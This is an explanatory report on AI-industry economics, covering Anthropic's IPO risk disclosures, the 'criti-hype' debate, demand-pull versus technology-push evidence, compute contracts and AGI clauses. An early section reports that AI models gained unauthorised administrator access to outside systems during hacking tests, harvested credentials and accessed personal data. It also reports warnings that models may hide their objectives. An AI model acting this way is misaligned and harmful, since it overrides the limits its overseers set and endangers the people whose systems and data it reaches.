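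*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also says that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with bad aims could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure whether models behave as intended as they get better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

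Mills also reported Anthropic's admission that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

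Mills called these the wildest risk warnings in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thought almost the opposite. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of controlling its models as mostly routine, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' filings, which do not mention human extinction. Mowshowitz, who has written about extinction risk for years, was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a much stronger claim than that AI "could" pose existential risks.

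In its IPO filing, Anthropic used the word "existential", but when it warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, it listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and harm to the business. This partly matches a prediction that the website The State of AI made before the filing became public. It expected lawyers to translate catastrophe into regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, because the rules are based on the assumption that the worst outcome for an investor is financial. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's warning leaves out most of the people who would bear the harm, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

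### Are the warnings a form of promotion?

As Anthropic prepared to sell its shares, some people dismissed the alarm about AI as "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Such suspicion predates the share sale. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated claims about a product's power but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists, but critics of AI companies extend the idea to the companies' own warnings.

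The AI Now Institute argues that talk of extinction makes flawed systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea that America must keep them from China. Belsunces uses the term "wishful worries" for imagined future threats that distract from present problems such as bias, energy use and lost jobs. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some chief executives want regulation that would shut out smaller competitors.

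Around 2000, promoters of nanotechnology and other fields promised cures and longer lives. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) suggests that such promises eventually became too optimistic to believe and that pessimistic forecasts, which then seemed more credible, could spread widely as a result. In 2013 the Oxford economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Newspapers worldwide turned this into a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would be gone by 2034. A 2014 Pew Research Center report, in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses, got almost no coverage. Audétat links the excitement to the investment that AI attracted in those years.

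Audétat's own history reveals a weakness in the case. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and news broke of how Cambridge Analytica had misused personal data in political campaigns. Talk of AI disruption quietened almost at once. Promoters seem to have benefited from imagined harm but been hurt by actual harm. Audétat also infers the effect on investment from the sequence of events, but AI was improving quickly in the same period, which would have drawn in money anyway.

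The main reply to the charge is that many of those giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 over fears about the technology and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction the same month. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". People who leave may still own shares, but they would then lose money if their warnings frightened investors.

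Anthropic's prospectus provides a second reply. If danger sold shares, the company had good reason to describe it vividly to buyers, but by Mowshowitz's account it did the opposite. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic and its advisers did not expect extinction risk to attract shareholders, though it doesn't rule out that warnings attract journalists, recruits or officials. The share sale itself is weak evidence either way. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (DMNews, 2026) reports that investors bought $81 billion of shares despite the warnings, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Investors could have bought because of the warnings, but Anthropic's revenue is a simpler explanation.

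A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its words. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company interested only in publicity would probably have given way. The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept losing business to limit how customers use its models, but it is weaker evidence that the company's warnings of extinction are sincere. Acting on those warnings would require different sacrifices, such as delaying a model.

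These replies address whether the warnings are sincere, but the AI Now Institute's argument does not require them to be insincere. A frightened scientist's honest warning can still convince an investor that the product is powerful. The warning may also be accurate, so evidence that fear helps AI companies raise money does not show whether AI is dangerous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the hardest case to classify because he has both warned about AI and invested in its growth. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, he published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay extrapolated trends in compute and training efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". It also warned that American AI companies were guarding their secrets badly and that far stronger systems could quickly follow AGI. Aschenbrenner then raised an investment fund of the same name, with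 backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and had invested in chip, infrastructure and power companies that would gain from an AI boom.

The essay also advertised the fund, whether or not Aschenbrenner meant it to. The fund gave him something to lose, which most forecasters do not have, and the forecast date of 2027 was only three years away. But the fund bet on companies that supply AI developers, and their shares can rise as soon as enough investors expect AGI. If the fund sold in time, it could profit even if 2027 passed without AGI.

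## What pushes innovation: new technology or demand

Investors who buy shares in AI's suppliers are betting that customers will eventually pay to use what the suppliers build. Economists have debated since the 1960s how much expected demand drives innovation. Supporters of technology push see new science and engineering as the main driver, while supporters of demand pull think companies mostly invent what they expect to sell. Their evidence comes largely from railways, medicines and wind turbines, so applying it to data centres requires care.

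### Patents that followed investment

Jacob Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, made the classic case that demand drives innovation. Schmookler grouped patents on machinery and equipment by the industry that would use them, so a papermaking machine counted under papermaking regardless of who invented it. According to *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982), the book covered up to 23 industries between 1936 and 1950. Differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents.

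The book's comparison could not show which came first. Schmookler's earlier paper, *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), examined the order of events in American railways over about a century. Investment, patents and share prices, which Schmookler used as a measure of expected profit, rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment, but the Patent Office took a year or two to grant them, so invention and investment probably moved at about the same time.

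In Schmookler's study of railways, growth in output or workforce usually peaked, and hit bottom, one to seven years before investment did. His team also listed about 250 important railway inventions and found that they had no consistent lead over investment, even after settling doubtful dates in favour of the theory that inventions set off investment booms. Schmookler concluded that railways bought equipment when demand strained their capacity, and that inventors worked hardest on the equipment railways were buying. An improvement to a locomotive earns far more when the industry is ordering a thousand locomotives than when it is ordering ten.

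Schmookler argued that demand drives invention, but he made an exception for inventions that found an industry, because they have to exist before anyone can place an order. This exception matters for AI because people still disagree about whether its founding phase is over.

A new technology in one industry can create demand in another. Oil refining's second period of rapid growth began in the 1900s, when cars created a demand for petrol. Similarly, a chipmaker with a large order from an AI company experiences demand pull. But if investors are funding that order because they believe in models that do not exist yet, the chain as a whole still depends on technology push. Final demand is therefore a better guide to what is driving innovation than any supplier's order book.

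Scherer tested Schmookler's findings on a much broader sample. Four students read 15,112 patents belonging to 443 large American companies and recorded where each invention came from and who would use it. Investment still predicted patents on equipment, but it accounted for only 54% of the variation, or 38% when Scherer measured proportional changes. For patents on materials, the best measure of demand accounted for about 20%.

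Scherer then looked at the industries that produced the inventions. Their sales alone accounted for 24% of the variation in patents. Scherer had already grouped industries by how rich their scientific knowledge seemed, and adding these groups raised the figure to 81%. Electronics and organic chemistry produced many more patents per dollar of sales than mechanical industries did. Some of that gap may exist because companies in some industries patent more readily than in others. Even so, it is strong evidence that companies responding to demand have much more scientific knowledge to draw on in some fields than in others.

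### Why a need is not the same as demand

By the late 1970s, several studies of individual companies had concluded that the market was the dominant influence on innovation, and governments were taking notice. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of the findings seriously flawed or invalid, mainly because the researchers had defined demand so broadly that it included almost any influence.

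Myers and Marquis (1969) classed three-quarters of the successful innovations in their study as responses to demand, but they reached that figure by combining market and manufacturing factors. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reports that 45% of the innovations began with a market factor, 30% with a manufacturing factor and 21% with a technical opportunity. Counting manufacturing factors as demand is questionable, because a factory manager may want a cheaper process even when customers don't want more of the product.

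Chidamber and Kon add that several of these studies compared successful products with failures and found that the successful ones met users' needs. That finding is close to a tautology, because a product nobody wants can hardly succeed. Schmookler (1962), in *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity*, made a claim with a similar weakness when he said that the demand for a new product might be "only latent", since anyone can attribute latent demand to a product once it has sold.

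Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test, which Chidamber and Kon describe as a demonstrable shift in the demand curve. The demand curve shows how much buyers would buy at each price. It shifts when they would buy more at the same price, perhaps because their incomes have risen. If a company finds a cheaper way to make something, cuts the price and sells more, the curve may not have moved.

AI companies' promises often describe needs rather than demand. Almost everyone would like a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but an AI company's revenue depends on how much a drugmaker will pay for a model that might help find one. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand matters, but objected to explanations of innovation that left out the supply of new technology. They worried that governments would cut basic research as a result.

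Dosi argued in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) that demand-pull and technology-push theories were both incomplete. Pull theories treated companies as if they were choosing from existing techniques, while push theories left out economic factors. Dosi proposed that engineers work within a technological paradigm, a shared approach to a class of problems that also defines what counts as an improvement. Progress within a paradigm follows a fairly steady trajectory. The silicon transistor is one example, with Moore's law as its trajectory. Training large models on ever more compute looks like another, with scaling laws in a role similar to that of Moore's law.

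This helps explain why strong demand can fail to produce a new technology, even though it may speed up progress on an existing one. By 2017, for example, the chip industry had not found a successor to the silicon transistor.

### Ageing patients and new drugs

Most of these studies also have trouble separating cause from effect, because good products create their own markets. A researcher who finds many new heart drugs and a large market for them cannot tell whether demand led companies to develop the drugs or the drugs created the market.

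Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), found a way round this by using a change that drug research had not caused. As America's baby-boom generation grew older, the market for medicines that young people use shrank and the market for those that middle-aged people use grew. The economists divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to see what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They kept those shares fixed, and calculated the potential market for every five-year period from 1970 to 2000:

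potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × the group's total income in that period)

Only the second term changes over time, so even a very effective new antidepressant cannot enlarge its own market in this calculation, except very slightly by keeping people alive. Acemoglu and Linn checked that effect separately.

They then compared potential markets with the number of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, approved. Their method accounted for lasting differences between drug categories, such as easier science, and for events that affected all drugs at once, such as a slowdown in approvals. The elasticity, or the percentage change in new drugs that goes with a 1% change in the potential market, was 3.8 for all non-generic drugs and 3.5 for drugs with an ingredient new to the American market. The standard errors were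 about 1.2, so the true figures could be considerably higher or lower.

An elasticity near 4 is less implausible than it sounds because Acemoglu and Linn found that actual use rose by about 4% for every 1% increase in the potential market, so new drugs seem to have grown roughly in proportion to actual use. By their calculation, with about ten approvals per category every five years, a 2.5% larger market should bring about one extra drug. That market growth was worth around $1.5 billion over a drug's typical 15-year life, compared with entry costs of about $800 million.

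The timing is especially relevant to AI. Drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to market size five years after approval, although the paper describes this evidence as inconclusive. Research typically starts 10 to 15 years before approval, so companies appear to have acted on changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead.

Acemoglu and Linn's estimates lose statistical significance when antibiotics are excluded, and the study found no significant link between the American market and patents, a result they leave unexplained. More importantly, the main elasticity measures how companies divide their research among diseases. When Acemoglu and Linn removed the adjustment for events affecting all drugs, the elasticity fell to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and 0.41 for those with new ingredients. Other changes over time explain part of the drop, but the study is much better evidence that a growing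 market redirects research than that it increases total research.

### Wind turbines and solar panels

Governments sometimes create a market on purpose, which offers another way to test whether demand drives innovation. California did this for wind power in the 1980s. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) examined whether the policy had encouraged important inventions, measured by patents that later patents cited often. Filings of these patents fell steeply just as the policy was creating a market worth billions of dollars.

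This evidence covers one technology in one period, and oil prices and federal research budgets for wind also fell during the 1980s. The result still contradicts the view that a large enough market will produce whatever inventions it needs. A policy that pays people to install turbines favors designs that already work, and a manufacturer with a full order book can earn more by refining its current design than by replacing it. Demand also encourages invention only if inventors believe the market will outlast the policy.

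Evidence from solar panels gave demand more support. *The impact of technology-push and demand-pull policies on technical change* (Peters, Schneider and colleagues, 2012) separated the effects of domestic policies from those of foreign ones. Public research funding mainly encouraged invention in the country that paid for it, whereas demand policies encouraged it both at home and abroad, so a German subsidy for solar panels can encourage a Japanese inventor. However, the study counted solar patents of all kinds, while Nemet singled out the most influential, so both findings can be right if demand mostly brings improvements to existing designs.

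By 2012 few researchers were still trying to decide whether technology or demand mattered more. Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona (2012), in *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, used statistical methods to map the most influential articles on the subject. They concluded that demand is a source of innovation, but that companies need their own competences to match it with technology. For example, a firm without chemists can do little to meet growing demand for heart drugs.

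### Demand that does not exist yet

Demand can be demonstrated by what customers already pay for, or expected because somebody believes they will pay for something later. Expected demand can attract investment before there are any buyers. Drug companies responded to expected demand if they started work on treatments for middle age while the baby boomers were still young. Scherer also found possible evidence of this. The patents in the sample were issued in 1976 and 1977, and investment in 1974 predicted them better than investment in 1972 or 1973. Filing and examination took more than two years on average, so the inventions probably dated from about 1974. The lack of a delay between demand and invention could be chance or could mean that inventors anticipated demand.

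Spending ahead of demand can therefore be sensible rather than a sign of hype, depending mainly on the quality of the forecast. In 1980 a drug company could count the 40-year-olds who would be 50 in 1990, and it knew roughly which illnesses 50-year-olds get. An AI company that extrapolates from current customers can make a similar but less reliable forecast. If it instead expects a future model to replace a large part of office work, it has to be right about what the model can do, what it will cost and whether employers will reorganise around it.

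A promissory narrative is a claim about future demand (pull) that is used to finance the development of new technology now (push). For example, a company might have paying customers for three data halls while building ten. Recent growth might justify another two, but the remaining five make sense only if the next generation of models can do work that current ones can't. Those five need far stronger evidence than the two, though the company may describe all ten as a response to demand and a critic may dismiss all seven without customers as speculation.

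Promises can also create demand directly. An employer may buy AI subscriptions for its staff because it expects competitors to do so, before anyone has measured a benefit. This counts as demand, since the employer pays, but it is less likely to last than demand from a firm that has seen its costs fall. Renewals a year or two later would help distinguish the two kinds of demand.

In Acemoglu and Linn's model, a company that develops a product long before its market arrives gives rivals time to produce a better one, so the best time to invest is usually shortly before demand appears. Applied to AI, this favours securing land and grid connections early, because they hold their value and take years to obtain. The case for training a model years before customers are ready is much weaker, since a competitor will probably have overtaken it by then. Chips fall in between, because they are slow to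 obtain in quantity but newer generations soon outperform them.

### Telling push from pull in AI

The most obvious way to test whether technology or demand came first is to look at the order of events. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate text. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, and most companies began to think about buying such a product only after that. The technology clearly came before the demand, as Schmookler would have expected of a founding invention. The order since then is harder to determine, because developers can now see which tasks customers pay for and train their models accordingly.

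A version of Schmookler's railway test would compare turning points in paid use of AI and in companies' spending on compute. If growth in paid use slows and companies cut that spending some months later, demand was probably driving it. If spending keeps rising through a long slowdown, expectations or rivalry must be sustaining it. But Schmookler could compare five complete cycles of railway investment, while commercial generative AI has so far had one long upswing. Because paid use and spending have both only risen, the correlation between them is very weak evidence about which causes the other.

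Anthropic's customers already pay for a good deal of its technology development. But some of them may be start-ups spending their investors' money, and those purchases depend on a promise of future returns as much as investment in a data centre does. The most convincing evidence of demand is a payment from an organisation outside the AI industry, made from its budget for ordinary running costs. Payments from a budget for experiments are weaker evidence, because managers can cancel an experiment without disrupting anything.

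Buyers' response to price is harder to observe but more informative. When a company halves its price, its revenue rises by half if usage triples but falls by a quarter if usage rises by only 50%. Cheaper AI could therefore enlarge the market or shrink it, and growth in usage alone is not enough to tell which has happened. Such growth also fails Mowery and Rosenberg's test, because people may just be responding to the lower price. Usage that grows while the price of the same model stays level or rises is a much better sign that demand has shifted.

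The rental price of compute allows a similar check. Rising rents and full data centres suggest that buyers want more than builders have supplied, while falling rents and idle chips suggest that builders have built too much. Analysts have to compare the same type of chip over time, since an old chip loses value when a better one appears, even if demand is strong. They also have to check who is renting, because AI companies racing to train larger models can fill data centres and push up rents without any increase in final demand.

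None of these tests solves the problem that Acemoglu and Linn faced, because better models themselves increase demand. Researchers would need a change in demand for AI that did not come from a change in the technology. If some American states allowed AI systems to do a certain kind of medical or legal work and others did not, the difference in spending would show how much demand the restrictions had held back. Researchers could then see whether developers moved effort towards that work.

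### How far the evidence carries over

The drug results are probably weak evidence about total investment in AI, which is the main subject of dispute. A company that develops a heart drug has to choose it over a drug for infections, so its research clearly reflects shifts in demand. A larger general-purpose model may improve at programming, translation and legal drafting together, so its developer has less need to choose among those markets.

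Its measure of success, FDA approval, has no good equivalent in AI either. The FDA approves a drug after trials of safety and effectiveness, whereas an AI company decides for itself when to release a model and what to call it. Patents are not a good measure either, because AI companies publish some of their most important methods and keep others secret.

Wind power also differs from AI in that households cannot tell whether their electricity came from a good turbine or a mediocre one, and won't pay more for the better design. Customers for AI can notice when a model makes fewer mistakes, and many pay extra for it, so demand probably rewards improvement more directly in AI than it did in Californian wind power. Nemet's finding may still apply to more radical changes, because customers who pay for today's kind of model give companies more reason to improve it than to look for a different approach.

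Patents protect a drugmaker from exact copies for years after approval. AI companies often see rivals match a new model within months, and then have to share the market or cut prices. A growing market should therefore give an AI company less incentive to invest than it gives a drugmaker. If AI companies still invest heavily, expected sales are probably not the only reason.

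## How promises become contracts and spending

Rivalry and conviction may push an AI company to build, but they give lenders little reason to expect repayment. To borrow, the company needs a sales forecast, and for models that do not exist yet, that forecast has to start from a claim about what they will be able to do.

### From a forecast to a share price

Suppose a company expects its models to handle routine office work by 2030. If it assumes that 100 million workers will use them and employers will pay $100 a month for each, it can forecast revenue of $120 billion a year. Scaling laws and test results lend some support to the claim about what the models will be able to do. The number of workers and the price are judgements, and doubling either doubles the forecast.

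OpenAI's own forecast is much higher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. The presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026, which means growth of about 77% a year.

Investors turn a revenue forecast into a valuation, the price of the whole company. A common method is to multiply revenue in some future year by what each dollar of it should be worth, then reduce the result because the money is years away:

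value in 2026 = (revenue in 2030 × multiple) ÷ (1 + yearly return investors require)⁴

If the company had revenue of $400 billion in 2030 and were valued at four times revenue, it would be worth $1.6 trillion that year. At a required return of 13%, it would be worth about $980 billion in 2026. If the same revenue arrived two years late, the 2026 value would fall to about $770 billion, even if opinions of the technology had not changed. In a real forecast on a similar scale, PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

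A higher valuation lets a company raise the same sum by giving up a smaller share of itself. OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, which gave the new investors about 13% of the company. At half that valuation, OpenAI would have had to give up about 23%.

Valuations also depend on sales. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later (Fortune, 2026), and sales explain a good part of the rise. Investors paid less for each dollar of sales as the company grew. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the valuation at $183 billion in September 2025, about 36 times annualised revenue, and at $380 billion in February 2026, about 27 times.

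### What a compute commitment binds a company to

AI companies spend much of the money they raise on compute, usually through contracts that run for several years. The buyer promises a minimum payment and the supplier promises capacity by certain dates. Anthropic has committed to pay at least about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so if a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it also start a year late.

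Anthropic can end even these three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not put things right, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Other deals are much less binding than their headlines suggest. Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The sum Anthropic cannot avoid is therefore closer to three months' payments, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX, which also competes with Anthropic in AI, could withdraw the capacity on the same notice. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

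A letter of intent binds the parties even less. Nvidia's widely reported plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was set out in one, and according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), the plan became a $30 billion purchase of shares.

Published totals differ because they include different things. Anthropic's first filing gave no overall figure, so reporters added up the parts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its number from an amendment of 10 November. OpenAI publishes no comparable filing, so outsiders have only AIStockWire's tally of announced contracts and the July presentation.

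| Company | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases in the October filing | Kahn |
| Anthropic | Up to $750 billion | Those purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the November amendment, mostly for compute | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Signed compute contracts at face value, including some upper limits | AIStockWire |
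| OpenAI | About $856 billion | Planned compute and infrastructure spending, 2026 to 2030 | Stan |

Some of the growth in Anthropic's total is new business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment.

OpenAI has both lowered and raised its spending plans. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, which it presented as a reduction from earlier plans. By July it was projecting $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, but Stan cautions that this may include infrastructure that the February figure left out.

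### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A company's survival depends more on when its payments are due than on their total. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to fall due before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less than the company has, which Kahn calls a mismatch. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of their contracts allow them to cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic reported about $10.8 billion in contracted work it had not yet delivered as of June 2026, or about 15% of one year's compute bill.

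A supermarket has a milder version of this problem, because it signs a long lease while its shoppers can leave at any time. But its sales are fairly predictable, whereas Anthropic's have been growing so fast that a slowdown could leave its income far below plan. The company acknowledges that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

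Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. This passes some of the risk to those customers, who are also betting on Anthropic's future models and will have less reason to switch if a rival's model turns out better.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately, with an option for up to $20 billion more. In a similar arrangement in November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia offered to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

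In OpenAI's $110 billion round, Amazon provided $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and both sell OpenAI compute or the chips that supply it. The Japanese investment group SoftBank provided the remaining $30 billion. It later became OpenAI's landlord as well, as Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's money goes to a customer and comes back as sales. The objection is serious when the investment pays for most of the purchases, since the sales are then weak evidence of demand. Amazon's first $5 billion covers about 5% of what Anthropic promised to spend with it, and the full $25 billion would cover a quarter. Anthropic has to get most of the money from its customers, lenders and other shareholders. Half of the money for the Microsoft purchase could come from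 the November investors, which makes that deal look much more circular.

Supplier finance is also ordinary. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars and learn a lot about who is likely to repay. A cloud company can likewise see how much compute an AI company uses. But a carmaker lends to millions of drivers who are unlikely to default together, whereas a few AI companies place most of the large compute orders.

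Investors and lenders release some of the finance only when an agreed milestone is met. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found an example in Amazon's quarterly report, a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic can therefore borrow more as its bills from Amazon grow. Because the milestone is Amazon building and connecting the capacity, Anthropic could meet every condition for borrowing while its own sales were falling.

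### The suppliers' own borrowing and building

Suppliers must build capacity before they can charge for it. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists 2026 capital spending plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total up to about $740 billion, about 80% more than the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported the four companies spent in 2025.

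Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at these four companies and Oracle by late October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), the count includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Adding this total to the AI companies' compute commitments would count some of the same data centres twice. For example, OpenAI has contracted with Oracle to pay for data centres that Oracle has to lease and equip.

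Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in, so they need savings, loans or new shareholders to cover the difference. Leasing reduces a company's upfront cost because another firm pays for the building or the chips, and the company pays rent for a fixed period. It usually still owes the rent if it stops needing the space.

Chip leases often involve a separate company that borrows money, buys the chips, rents them to an AI company and repays its lenders from the rent. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one such deal, worth roughly $36 billion, to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic with support from the chip designer Broadcom. Park, writing for the website Forkast, puts total such debt at $71 billion. Both sources are less reliable than a company filing, but Anthropic's own filing confirms that chip leases make up a large part of its commitments.

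Lenders to such a company can seize the chips if the tenant stops paying rent. The chips are weaker collateral than a house, because newer chips will have reduced their value by then, and the tenant may have stopped paying because demand for compute fell generally. Lenders therefore value a guarantee from a company like Broadcom, which wants to sell the chips and whose shareholders then take on the risk.

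Some AI companies also want to own more of the data centres they use. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own. Ownership would save it from paying a supplier's profit margin, but would leave it with the buildings if demand fell short of expectations.

### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit. The definition mattered because their contract changed each company's rights once AGI arrived, and OpenAI alone could decide when that was. A declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

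Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came soon and Microsoft if it came late, whatever either believed about the technology. OpenAI's public optimism could also have become evidence in a dispute, since a company that tells the public it knows how to build AGI will struggle to argue later that it is nowhere near doing so.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent panel of experts the decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to OpenAI's summary of the terms, it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and kept access to its technology until 2032, including any AGI models. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's compute business first. The panel removed the conflict of interest but would still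 have had to decide what AGI meant.

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI trigger six months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. Quartz (2026) reports the rate as 20% of revenue, and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports the cap. If OpenAI earned the $350 billion it forecasts for 2030, 20% of that year's revenue would be $70 billion, nearly twice the cap. The cap therefore saves OpenAI the most if its promises come true, and Microsoft no longer risks losing its payments to a declaration of AGI.

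The companies had more reason to remove the clause if they thought AGI might come before 2030, because an argument over a distant event would have done them little harm. Its removal therefore doesn't show that either company had stopped expecting AGI.

### Is it riskier to spend too little?

Executives often defend this spending by comparing the risk of investing too little with the risk of investing too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the risk of doing too little was higher. Amodei was more even-handed at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, saying that too little capacity could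 send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it.

A standard economics problem makes the comparison more exact. A newsagent has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let U be the profit lost for each paper the shop is short, and V the loss on each paper left over. Expected profit is highest when the probability that the order covers demand is U ÷ (U + V).

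Anthropic says it currently earns more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If the figure is exactly two, each dollar of missing compute loses a dollar of profit, and each dollar of idle compute wastes a dollar. Because these losses are equal, the company should order enough compute for its middle forecast of demand.

Pichai's claim therefore needs another reason, and he gave a good one. Alphabet can use spare data centres for search, YouTube or its cloud customers. If reuse recovered three-quarters of the cost, V would fall to 0.25 and the ratio would rise to 0.8, so Alphabet should build enough to cover demand in four cases out of five. The ratio would also rise if Alphabet lost customers permanently, because each missing dollar of compute would then lose it more than one sale.

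Too much capacity can bankrupt a company that has no other businesses. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. In the newsagent's formula, planning for that percentile is the best choice only if idle compute does nine times as much harm as missing compute. Amodei was describing caution about being able to pay bills and did not cite a formula, and outsiders cannot see the forecasts behind the percentile. But his statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that under-investing is the greater danger for everyone in the industry.

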